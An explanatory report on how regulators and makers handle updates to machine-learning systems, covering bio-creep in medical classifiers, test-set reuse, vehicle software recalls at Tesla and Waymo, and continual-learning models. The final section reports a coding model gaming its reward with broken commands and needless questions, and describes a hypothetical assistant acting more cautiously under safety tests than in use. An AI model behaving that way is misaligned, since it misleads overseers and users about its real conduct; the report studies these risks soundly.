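Comparing each new version with the previous one can reveal a large regression but miss a slow decline over many updates. Suppose the eye-disease classifier starts with a sensitivity of 80 percent. Its change plan sets a non-inferiority margin of 10 points, and each update lowers sensitivity by 3 points.

| Version | Sensitivity | Loss against the previous version | Loss against the original |
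|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | | |
| Update 1 | 77% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Update 2 | 74% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Update 3 | 71% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Update 4 | 68% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Update 5 | 65% | 3 points | 15 points |

Each update passes when the maker compares it with the version before it, but the fourth would already fall outside the margin if the maker compared it with the original. The original misses 200 of every 1,000 people with the disease, and the fifth update misses 350. This can happen even if the maker measures everything perfectly and follows its plan.

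*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug research. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), a paper on migraine treatment, explains how it happens with drugs. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial shows the same for drug C against drug B. If nobody tests these drugs against a placebo again, small losses can build up unnoticed.

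Regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the older drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014). If three new drugs are approved in a row, each tested against the one before, the third could in the worst case keep only an eighth of the original drug's effect. Drug companies take years to run three trials, but a software company can release three updates in six weeks.

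### Which version to compare with

Feng and colleagues simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of a medical classifier. The company may change anything about the model and react to earlier decisions. An automatic policy tests each proposal on newly collected patient data, and doctors receive the latest approved version. An update is acceptable if it improves sensitivity or specificity and lowers neither by more than 5 points.

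They compared six policies:

- **Fixed** keeps the first version forever.
- **Blind** approves everything.
- **Reset** tests each proposal against the latest approved version.
- **Baseline** tests each proposal against the original.
- **BAC** (bad approval count) tests each proposal against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios) makes the same comparisons but tolerates more errors from a company that has proved real improvements.

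In one simulation, each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other. The company alternated which measure fell, so every two approved updates lowered both by 1.25 points. In another, proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. In a third, the company retrained its model on a growing set of data. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

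| Policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs | Growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

Under Reset, the gradual decline took about 7 points off both sensitivity and specificity. Baseline prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation, where the classifier had become much better than the original. A company that only has to match a weak original can give up most of its gains. BAC and BABR avoided both problems because they compared each proposal with the good intermediate versions as well as the original.

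Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to produce bio-creep, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. They think it could happen if a company made its product cheaper by using fewer inputs, or repeatedly fitted its model too closely to its training data. A company whose proposed changes are usually improvements may never have the problem. Reset did slightly better than the stricter policies in the other two simulations.

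A fixed reference is stricter in practice than the 3-point example suggests, because an update passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. If the measurement is uncertain by 5 points either way, roughly as in the Fibresolve test, the second update, which scores 6 points below the original, could be 11 points worse. It would therefore fail against the original, but all five updates would still pass against their predecessors.

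The version that engineers compare an update with matters for cars too. Suppose a manufacturer releases 26 updates a year and each raises the incident rate by 2 percent. After a year the rate is 1.02²⁶ = 1.67 times the original. If the fleet starts with one incident per million kilometres, engineers would need about 15 billion kilometres of driving to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a single 2 percent rise. A million cars, each driving 60 kilometres a week with the system on, would take about five years to cover that distance. But engineers could detect the whole 67 percent rise from two or three days of the same fleet's driving if they compared the new rate with the original and allowed for differences in weather and traffic.

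### Sharing out the risk of error

Tests also make mistakes by chance. A test with a 5 percent false-approval rate approves, on average, one in 20 unacceptable updates. If a company submits 20 unacceptable updates and each faces an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A company that releases an update every two weeks would submit 20 in 40 weeks. Few companies would submit 20 unacceptable updates, however. If only two of the 20 were unacceptable, the chance that at least one of them passes would be about 10 percent.

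Regulators can limit this risk by capping the chance of a false approval across the whole series of tests. Dividing a 5 percent cap equally among 20 tests gives each a false-approval rate of 0.25 percent, which keeps the total risk just under 5 percent. This also makes good updates less likely to be approved. Suppose a test has enough patients to give a particular good update an 80 percent chance of approval at the 5 percent level. At 0.25 percent, the same update has only a 37 percent chance, and the company would need about 2.2 times as many patients to bring it back to 80 percent.

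BAC allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 steps. It counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. Each test uses part of this error budget, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. For a company that releases a version every two weeks, the limit allows about one bad approval every three years. An unlimited window would give lasting protection, but the budget would run out and later updates would have almost no chance of approval.

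BABR enlarges the budget whenever a version proves better than the current benchmark, and that version then becomes the new benchmark. Feng and colleagues reward proven improvements rather than approvals because a company could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

These limits delay improvements. In the growing-data simulation, average sensitivity over the whole run was 92.2 percent under Blind, 84.0 percent under Reset and 82.5 percent under BAC. Most of the loss in sensitivity therefore came from testing at all, and BAC's stricter limits added only 1.5 points. The first model was poor because it had learned from just 20 patients, so a delay would probably reduce sensitivity less for a mature device.

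A cap on the number of updates is simpler. With a cap of five, and each update tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of approving at least one bad update is at most 23 percent. But a cap does little about bio-creep if the margin is wide, because five updates that each lose almost 10 points could take sensitivity from 80 percent to just over 30. To keep the total loss below 10 points, each update would need a margin of 2 points, and a test with that margin needs about 25 times as many patients as one with a 10-point margin. A company that had used up its five updates would also need a full review before releasing an urgent fix.

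Feng and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with experts reviewing the device thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic policy approving updates in between.

### Why a test set wears out

All of these calculations assume that the company tests each update on new patients, which is expensive. If the company updates every two weeks, a test that needs 1,000 patients would use 26,000 a year, and specialists would have to diagnose each one. Companies therefore have a strong reason to reuse the same test set, as IMVARIA did for the second version of Fibresolve.

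Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 patients. Each version is really 80 percent accurate, and the versions make their mistakes independently. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 87 percent. If the company releases the version with that score, it will seem to have gained 7 points, but it will still be 80 percent accurate on new patients. Reusing the same patients once does little harm, but the problem grows as the company tries more versions.

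A company can exploit a test set without seeing any of the patients in it. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who learned only whether each proposed change had passed. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer slightly changed the weight of an irrelevant variable and kept moving it in the same direction as long as the changes passed.

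The developer submitted 50 proposals, and the test set had 100 patients. When each proposal was tested separately at the 10 percent significance level, at least one inferior version passed in 75 percent of runs. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

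One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed, and to set the error budget to cover every update the developer could have proposed. Each test has two possible results, and each result can lead to a different next proposal, so 15 tests create 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible proposals. Dividing a 10 percent budget equally among them leaves about 0.0003 percent for each, which makes approval very difficult.

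Feng and colleagues reduce this drawback by recycling the budget, so that when an update is approved, its share goes to later tests. This works because the budget limits the chance of making even one bad approval. If the update was good, approving it was not an error, and its share is still available. If it was bad, the series already contains a bad approval, and passing on the share cannot make that outcome more likely.

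They also use the similarity between versions. In their strictest arrangement, the company files an exact recipe for a series of hypothetical updates before testing starts. The closer its real updates stay to that recipe, the less correction they need. This could fit well with a PCCP, which already has to describe how the company will retrain its model.

In a simulation with up to 15 updates and a test set of 800 patients, dividing the budget equally led to two approvals on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and filing a recipe to 5.5. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with a recipe and 0.75 with equal division. In a task using real intensive-care records to predict dangerously low blood pressure, the methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the FDA, but the paper does not represent the agency's views.

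Keeping test results secret makes it harder for engineers to find regressions, because they need to see which cases the new version got wrong. The company could keep two test sets, letting engineers study the failures in one and using the other only for approval. This would require data from more patients.

### When the patients change

The original version's performance can change even if its software does not. Suppose the eye-disease classifier detected 80 percent of cases at approval but detects only 72 percent among today's patients. An update that detects 75 percent of cases among today's patients is 5 points below the original's score at approval but 3 points above its current score. The maker therefore has to keep a working copy of the original and run it on the new test set. The maker also needs to set a minimum acceptable score, because if the original's detection rate had fallen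 to 60 percent, an update that detected 55 percent would still be within the 10-point margin.

Even BAC can fail when the better version keeps changing with conditions. In one of the 2019 simulations, its last approved version had a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, whereas the first version would have had 77.3 percent. The gap was smaller on average over the whole run, with 68.7 percent for BAC and 71.2 percent for the first version.

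*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a policy for this situation. The policy tries approval strategies that range from cautious to quick, and gives more weight to those that have worked well on recent patients. It can also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss, such as the cost of sending the patient to a specialist. Feng proves that the average loss will not exceed this fixed loss by more than a chosen margin if the patient population changes only by a limited amount at each step.

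This guarantee covers only the average over time, so good months can offset a bad one. A device that declined every case would also satisfy it. The policy also requires correct diagnoses for a new group of patients at every step, and for some diseases doctors take months or years to confirm a diagnosis.

### How regulators treat cumulative change

American law gives change plans a fixed reference point. Under section 515C, codified in the U.S. Code, the FDA may clear a plan for a 510(k) device only if the changed device would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older device the FDA compared it with.

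Comparing each update with both the original and the latest version, as in the FDA's December 2024 guidance, would prevent the decline from 80 to 65 percent, but it could miss the loss of earlier improvements. Suppose early updates raise sensitivity from 80 to 90 percent, and the next six each lower it by 3 points. The last version detects 72 percent of cases. It is within a 10-point margin on both comparisons, at 3 points below its predecessor and 8 below the original, but it is 18 points below the best version. Comparing it with every approved version, as BAC does, would reveal the loss.

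The plan's impact assessment covers the combined effect of all the changes, but the maker writes the assessment before it makes any of them. If the plan lets the maker retrain whenever it has collected enough new data, a single entry in the plan could lead to dozens of versions of the model, and nobody can know in advance how their effects will add up.

The FDA also asked makers to explain how newer data would supplement or replace older data. The guidance recommends keeping the test set away from engineers. This prevents them from training on it directly, but a developer can still learn about it from a long series of passes and failures.

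The reference can also move when the FDA clears a later version. Makers whose devices have no plan must decide for themselves whether a change needs a new 510(k). In slides on its 2017 guidance, the FDA tells them to compare the modified device with the version it most recently cleared. Small changes are therefore assessed together until the FDA clears a new version, which becomes the reference for later changes. A reviewer who wants to detect bio-creep across several clearances has to look further back than the latest one.

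China's medical device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), compares a retrained model with the last registered version. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026) explains that if only the training data have changed, the maker must submit the update when the model's performance differs from the registered version's by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the maker can handle the change itself.

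This rule has a serious weakness, because a small test can easily miss a large loss. Suppose a maker tests the old and new versions on separate groups of 100 people with the disease, and sensitivity falls from 80 to 70 percent. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the change would count as minor. With 400 people in each group, the same fall would be significant, and the maker would have to submit the update. Unless the regulator also sets a minimum test size, a maker that wants to avoid review has a reason to test on fewer patients.

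## What late updates and hasty updates have cost

A stricter test stops more bad updates, but it also holds back more good ones. How strict the test should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does once the system is in use.

If a known fault causes *h* incidents a week and further testing of the fix would take *w* weeks, waiting leads to *hw* incidents. If the company releases the fix now, the release may, with probability *p*, contain a regression that the extra testing would have caught. The regression would cause *r* incidents a week for the *t* weeks it takes to detect and remove it, so the expected number of incidents from releasing now is *prt*.

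If a fault causes two incidents a week and testing the fix takes 26 weeks, 52 incidents occur during testing. Suppose one fix in ten contains a regression that causes 20 incidents a week. Releasing the fix at once then leads to an average of eight incidents if the company removes the regression after four weeks, or 52, the same as waiting, if removal takes 26 weeks. Incidents are rarely equally serious, but the time a company takes to notice a bad update matters a great deal.

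American recall files are a useful source for these times, because companies include a dated account of how they found and fixed each defect.

### Known faults that waited for a fix

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 13 May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into its driving system after reports of incidents. One problem was that the cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, the defect caused no injuries and affected software released before 7 November 2024, almost six months after the investigation opened. Waymo reported the recall on 12 May 2025, according to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025). That was another six months after the fix, so recall dates are a poor guide to when cars became safer.

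Waymo acted faster after an incident on 20 April 2026, when one of its empty cars detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing the permanent fix when it filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May. The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so a recent update probably did not introduce the fault.

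Restricting a system in this way cuts *h* while the company works on the repair. Passengers lose some service, but engineers no longer have to choose between leaving people exposed to the hazard and rushing the fix.

Restrictions only help if they last until the problem is fixed. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones on Phoenix freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight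 to avoiding other hazards, problems that the April measures had evidently not fully fixed.

Long waits are common in vehicle recalls generally. In NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), about 79 percent of recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy within two months of the manufacturer reporting the fault, but the rest accounted for 47 percent of the recalled vehicles. These figures include mechanical faults, for which manufacturers may have to design and supply new parts, and exclude any time between discovering a fault and reporting it.

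Investigations can take even longer. NHTSA spent 17 months on its preliminary evaluation of whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects poor visibility and warns the driver, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). But a long investigation doesn't always leave a serious hazard unfixed. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

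When an update to a diagnostic device is late, the harm is mostly missed diagnoses, which are harder to trace to a software version than a crash is. The FDA's review times measure how long makers wait for a decision, not the harm to patients in the meantime. Suppose drift has lowered the eye-disease classifier's sensitivity from 80 to 72 percent, and clinics use it on 1,000 people with the disease each month. It would miss 80 more of them a month than before, or 400 over a five-month review.

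Retraining would not necessarily catch those patients, because an updated model can catch more patients overall and still miss more in one group than it did before. This happened with the hospital admissions model that Siddappa and colleagues tested.

### Tesla's withdrawn update of October 2021

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of what it then called Full Self-Driving Beta to early-access customers. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) lists 11,704 affected cars.

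Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warning and braking features, returned the software to an earlier version, or both. Engineers reproduced the fault and found its cause by Sunday evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. When Tesla filed its report on Friday, all but 17 cars had the correction or a later version.

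When a car woke from certain standby modes, two of its chips could fail to communicate properly. The networks that process video then ran less consistently and could give wrong speeds for nearby vehicles, which triggered the braking. The fault arose in the software and hardware around the networks, not in their training, so engineers who had tested only the networks would probably have missed it.

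Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but its quick response left some cars without automatic emergency braking until they received the correction. That was probably a sensible tradeoff for a day or two. It would have been harder to justify if the repair had taken months.

The company also had the advantage that the group was small, every car had a driver, and nobody could overlook a car that braked for no reason. A network that missed pedestrians slightly more often would have led to far fewer complaints on its first morning.

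### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and it requires the driver to pay attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes an investigation into Autopilot crashes and how well the system kept drivers engaged. The agency opened this stage of the investigation on 8 June 2022, according to NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024). It began a series of meetings with Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December.

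Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Its remedy had five parts:

- an option to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk, so that a driver who overrode the steering would also disengage the cruise control
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver turned Autopilot on
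- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
- larger and more prominent alerts on some models

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* concludes that the controls and warnings had been insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision.

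NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) explains the agency's doubts. The agency had found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery road, and five followed an accidental steering override. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they could not identify any difference in when the old and new software began issuing warnings. The one-pull option was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

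The test result and the default setting are stronger grounds for doubting the remedy than the twenty crashes. Nobody expected the remedy to prevent every crash, and the count is reported without the distance driven, so it can't establish that the remedy failed. Customers had to find and turn on one part of the remedy themselves, so installing the update didn't guarantee they would benefit from that part.

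This is a doubtful example of haste, because the recall came eighteen months after that stage of the investigation began. NHTSA still had basic questions about the remedy. It also asked why Tesla had released other updates related to the same crashes, including one to reduce skidding on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

By the end of 2025, 98.8 percent of the recalled cars had received the software remedy, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The average completion rate for vehicle recalls ranged from about 62 to 73 percent across recall years 2021 to 2024 in NHTSA's annual figures. Over-the-air updates can therefore solve the problem of owners who never visit a dealer, but a high completion rate is not evidence that the repair works.

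### Waymo and school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove off while children could still be crossing.

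According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the older features had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo does not specify whether the new prediction method involved retraining a network, but retraining could cause the same kind of regression. A test of prediction accuracy might have shown an improvement while a component that relied on the predictions became dangerous.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and later identified an event on 22 September as the first known case. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the prompt. Waymo's engineers traced the cause that month. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

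Violations continued. On 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, a lawyer for the district complained that five of the incidents came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about software updates. Waymo had only begun the rollout that day, so some of those five cars may have had the old software. But The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three incidents in Austin after the rollout ended, and Education Week (2026) put the district's total at 23 by late January.

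At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigation agency, counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo. The software had correctly stopped the car but allowed the assistant's answer to override that decision, so a fix to the planner alone could not have prevented the violation.

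On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said its fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

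The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not disclosed the total, so suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 before the fix and 60 after. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, so the earlier rate was about 20 a month. If the other 60 were spread from mid-November to the end of March, the later rate was about 13 a month. In that case, the fix helped but left most of the problem in place. Other assumptions would give a different answer, and changes in the number of cars or school days would also affect the comparison.

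The company knew of no collisions linked to the original fault, but that was partly luck. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street.

### Faults from ordinary software

Updates can also break things unrelated to learning. On 10 April 2026 Tesla's engineers heard that a company test car running version 2026.8.6 had been slow to display its rear camera image. The screen could stay blank for up to 11 seconds after the car woke up. Tesla stopped the rollout that day and released a fix the next. By then the version had reached customers, and Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) covers 218,868 cars. It lists 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, but no known collisions.

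In 2025, some Volvo hybrid and electric cars could lose their brakes completely while going downhill. CBT News traces the problem to a software version introduced that April, which included a change meant to make the brake pedal feel less stiff. Volvo issued a recall on 12 June, but about 1,000 of the 11,469 affected cars still lacked the corrected software on 15 July, according to NHTSA. The agency told their owners not to use regenerative braking, which slows a car by recovering energy, until they had the update.

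Repeated updates sometimes fix problems without a recall. NHTSA documented 159 incidents with Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which moves a car to its owner without anyone in the driver's seat. All involved minor property damage. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that the agency decided six over-the-air updates had dealt with the problems. Learning from failures in this way is easier to defend when the damage is minor.

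### How long detection and repair took

In this table, detection means the first known event or report, which may come before anyone understands the cause.

| Case | Release to detection | Detection to remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla false braking, 2021 | Overnight | About one day |
| Tesla Autopilot controls, 2023 | Not tied to one release | 18 months from the June 2022 investigation to the recall |
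| Waymo school buses, 2025 | 33 days | 44 days to the first updated cars, 56 to the last |
| Tesla rear camera, 2026 | Release date not given | One day |
| Waymo construction zones, 2026 | Not tied to one release | 66 days to the first updated cars, 79 to the last |
| Waymo flooded roads, 2026 | Not tied to one release | Restrictions the same day; permanent fix unfinished 16 days later |

The 33 days for school buses include the weeks before Waymo deployed the release widely. The first known event came within about a week of wide deployment, but engineers did not recognise the pattern until October. Tesla's false braking was easier to detect because thousands of drivers experienced it and could complain.

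Waymo counted 12 citations linked to the school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, delaying the fix for a 26-week assessment while the cars kept driving would have led to about 44 more. A faster fix was clearly better than such a delay, but if Waymo had kept its cars away from school buses at pick-up and drop-off times, it could have avoided many of those violations and had longer to test the fix.

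These cases favor restricting the system immediately and taking more time over the permanent repair. That policy works for a taxi fleet that can avoid certain roads, but less well for a diagnostic device whose patients have no good alternative. The cases do not show whether hasty or late updates generally do more harm.

### What recall files cannot settle

A recall file has no comparison group, so a count of Waymo's violations means little on its own. For example, five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus in January belonged to other drivers, though that doesn't excuse the Waymo. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. To compare Waymos with human drivers, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

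Companies and cities also find incidents in different ways. Waymo owns its taxis and can review their data, while Tesla learned of the false braking from customers. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, and a city without them would report fewer violations even if its robotaxis drove just as badly. Companies also differ in which problems they treat as safety defects, so a careful company may file more recalls than a careless one.

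The harm that a quick update prevents is not recorded. If Tesla fixes a fault on Monday that would have caused a crash on Tuesday, there is no crash to count. Recall records also over-represent updates that went wrong, and they do not show how many other updates the same companies released without trouble. Estimating *p*, the chance that an update contains a serious regression, requires that number.

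NHTSA's request to Tesla in the Autopilot query is a good model of what companies should record. The agency asked for weekly distances driven with the system on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked when each car received and installed the update, and how many warnings drivers got before and after the update. For updates outside the recall, it asked how much Tesla had expected them to reduce crashes and how much they did.

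Even those figures could mislead if the owners who installed an update first were also the most careful drivers. A company could avoid this by choosing at random which cars get an update first and comparing the two groups until the rest receive it. This would still work poorly for rare events. If half of Waymo's fleet had received the school-bus fix two weeks before the other half, the unfixed cars would have been expected to get only 1.7 citations in those two weeks, with an 18 percent chance of getting none. Waymo would have had to count every encounter with a stopped bus, including those in which a car began to move and then stopped again. It would also be wrong to leave half the fleet with a known fault merely to collect data. Keeping those cars away from school buses would address that objection, but they would then provide no comparison.

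Randomised rollouts are better for routine improvements than for urgent repairs. To measure the harm caused by late updates, companies would have to publish when they learned of a fault, when a fix was ready and when it reached each car, along with the incidents and distance driven between those dates. The maker of a diagnostic device could run the old and new versions on the same patients while doctors used only the approved one. Once doctors had confirmed the diagnoses, the maker could count the cases each version caught that the other missed.

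## Systems that learn in use or depend on someone else's model

An old version can be compared with a new one only if both stay the same long enough to test. A system that learns from its users may never stay the same that long. A product built on another company's model can also change overnight, even when its own maker has changed nothing.

### How a test result expires

Developers usually train a language model, freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), evaluate it and then release it, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains. A government institute can therefore test a model and know that users will get the same one. Under continual learning, the weights keep changing during use, so the institute's report gradually stops describing the model people are talking to.

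The Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. At release it refuses to write malware, but ordinary use can then change its behaviour without any attacker. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason, so it refuses less. It might even learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than elsewhere.

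The CodeBot thought experiment is based on a real weakness. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites research in which seemingly benign fine-tuning weakened a model's earlier safety behaviour. The same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, so new learning can overwrite either. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adds that an attacker could inject false data to steer a model that absorbs new information quickly.

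The Initiative also worries that a model under constant evaluation would learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Engineers can avoid this by saving a copy of the weights every night and testing the copy with learning switched off. If all users share one model, continual learning then amounts to nightly releases, and engineers could hold each one back until it passes.

That doesn't work if every car learns separately. The 40,000 Dutch cars with Tesla's system would then run 40,000 different versions, each driving about 60 kilometres a week with the system on. If one car went a year without incidents, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its version has less than about one incident per 1,000 kilometres.

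One remedy the Initiative proposes is a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may differ from the version that evaluators tested before it needs a new evaluation. This difference is hard to measure. A bound on average performance, for example, would not have triggered a new evaluation of the hospital admissions model that overlooked untested patients after its update.

The Initiative also suggests looking inside the network. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check after every batch of updates that all 50 still worked. That would take much less work than trying every possible prompt, but current methods for finding such features assume a model that doesn't change.

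### How close such systems are

In January 2026 the Initiative thought continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for the most capable models. In June, *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) described current language models as largely static, because learning new tasks tends to make a model worse at old ones. But interest is growing. In September, Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) reported that a Chinese team had entered the field with its own model, joining the computer scientist Richard Sutton and a co-founder of OpenAI.

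The coding company Cursor already comes close to having a model that learns in use. It turns users' interactions with its coding model, Composer, into reward signals, retrains the model on them and produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. At that rate, it could release more than 870 checkpoints during a 26-week assessment.

Cursor measured modest gains, according to a summary on daily.dev. The model's edits survived 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. But the model also learned to exploit the scoring by producing broken commands to avoid negative rewards and putting off edits with unnecessary questions. Programmers notice such tricks quickly and can undo a bad edit. A driving system that learned to avoid penalties by handing control back to the driver at difficult junctions would be much more dangerous.

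*In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the loss of certification as a bigger drawback of learning after release than computing time. Test reports and outside approvals all refer to one exact file, so the paper describes a way for a compressed model to update its weights without changing the file its developer shipped. This would keep the paperwork formally correct, but a model that has learned something gives different answers, so the old test results could still be wrong.

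According to CERRE, the AI Act's exemption for planned learning applies only while a system stays within the limits of its original risk assessment. The FDA's change plans can cover automatic updates, but Freyer and colleagues point out that they can't accommodate open-ended learning, because nobody can list in advance what the system will learn. American carmakers need no prior approval to sell a car that learns.

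### When a supplier replaces the model

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads nurses' notes in an emergency department and ranks patients by urgency, using a general-purpose language model run by a supplier. The company tested the assistant with one version of the model, and the supplier now replaces that version.

CERRE considers a similar case, in which a vendor of recruitment software replaces the underlying model with a newer one and the accuracy changes significantly. The "provider" (broadly, the company that puts the system on the market) may need a new assessment if the first one didn't anticipate the change. The triage assistant's provider is its maker.

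A hospital that made a substantial modification itself would become the provider and take over the duty. A hospital that turned an ordinary chatbot into a triage tool would too, because triage is a high-risk purpose.

EU guidance on product rules doesn't require providers to repeat tests of anything a modification didn't affect. This helps a company much less when it replaces the model that processes every note than when it replaces one sensor.

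The maker therefore has to reassess a change that it didn't make and can't inspect. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the maker and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) explains why this will be difficult. The maker may rent the model through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer. The developer may not know that anyone is using its model for triage.

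Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts, so that the developer tells the cloud company, which tells the maker. Suppliers should announce updates unprompted, because a maker can't ask about a change it doesn't know about. Published information should state which version it covers. A chain requires fewer agreements than separate contracts with every supplier, but each company in it could delay a warning about a dangerous update.

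He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it. That is fair to a supplier whose customer hides what it is building, but it could leave makers of medical products with fewer models to choose from. Microsoft, one of the companies that supported or contributed to CERRE's series, sells access to other developers' models.

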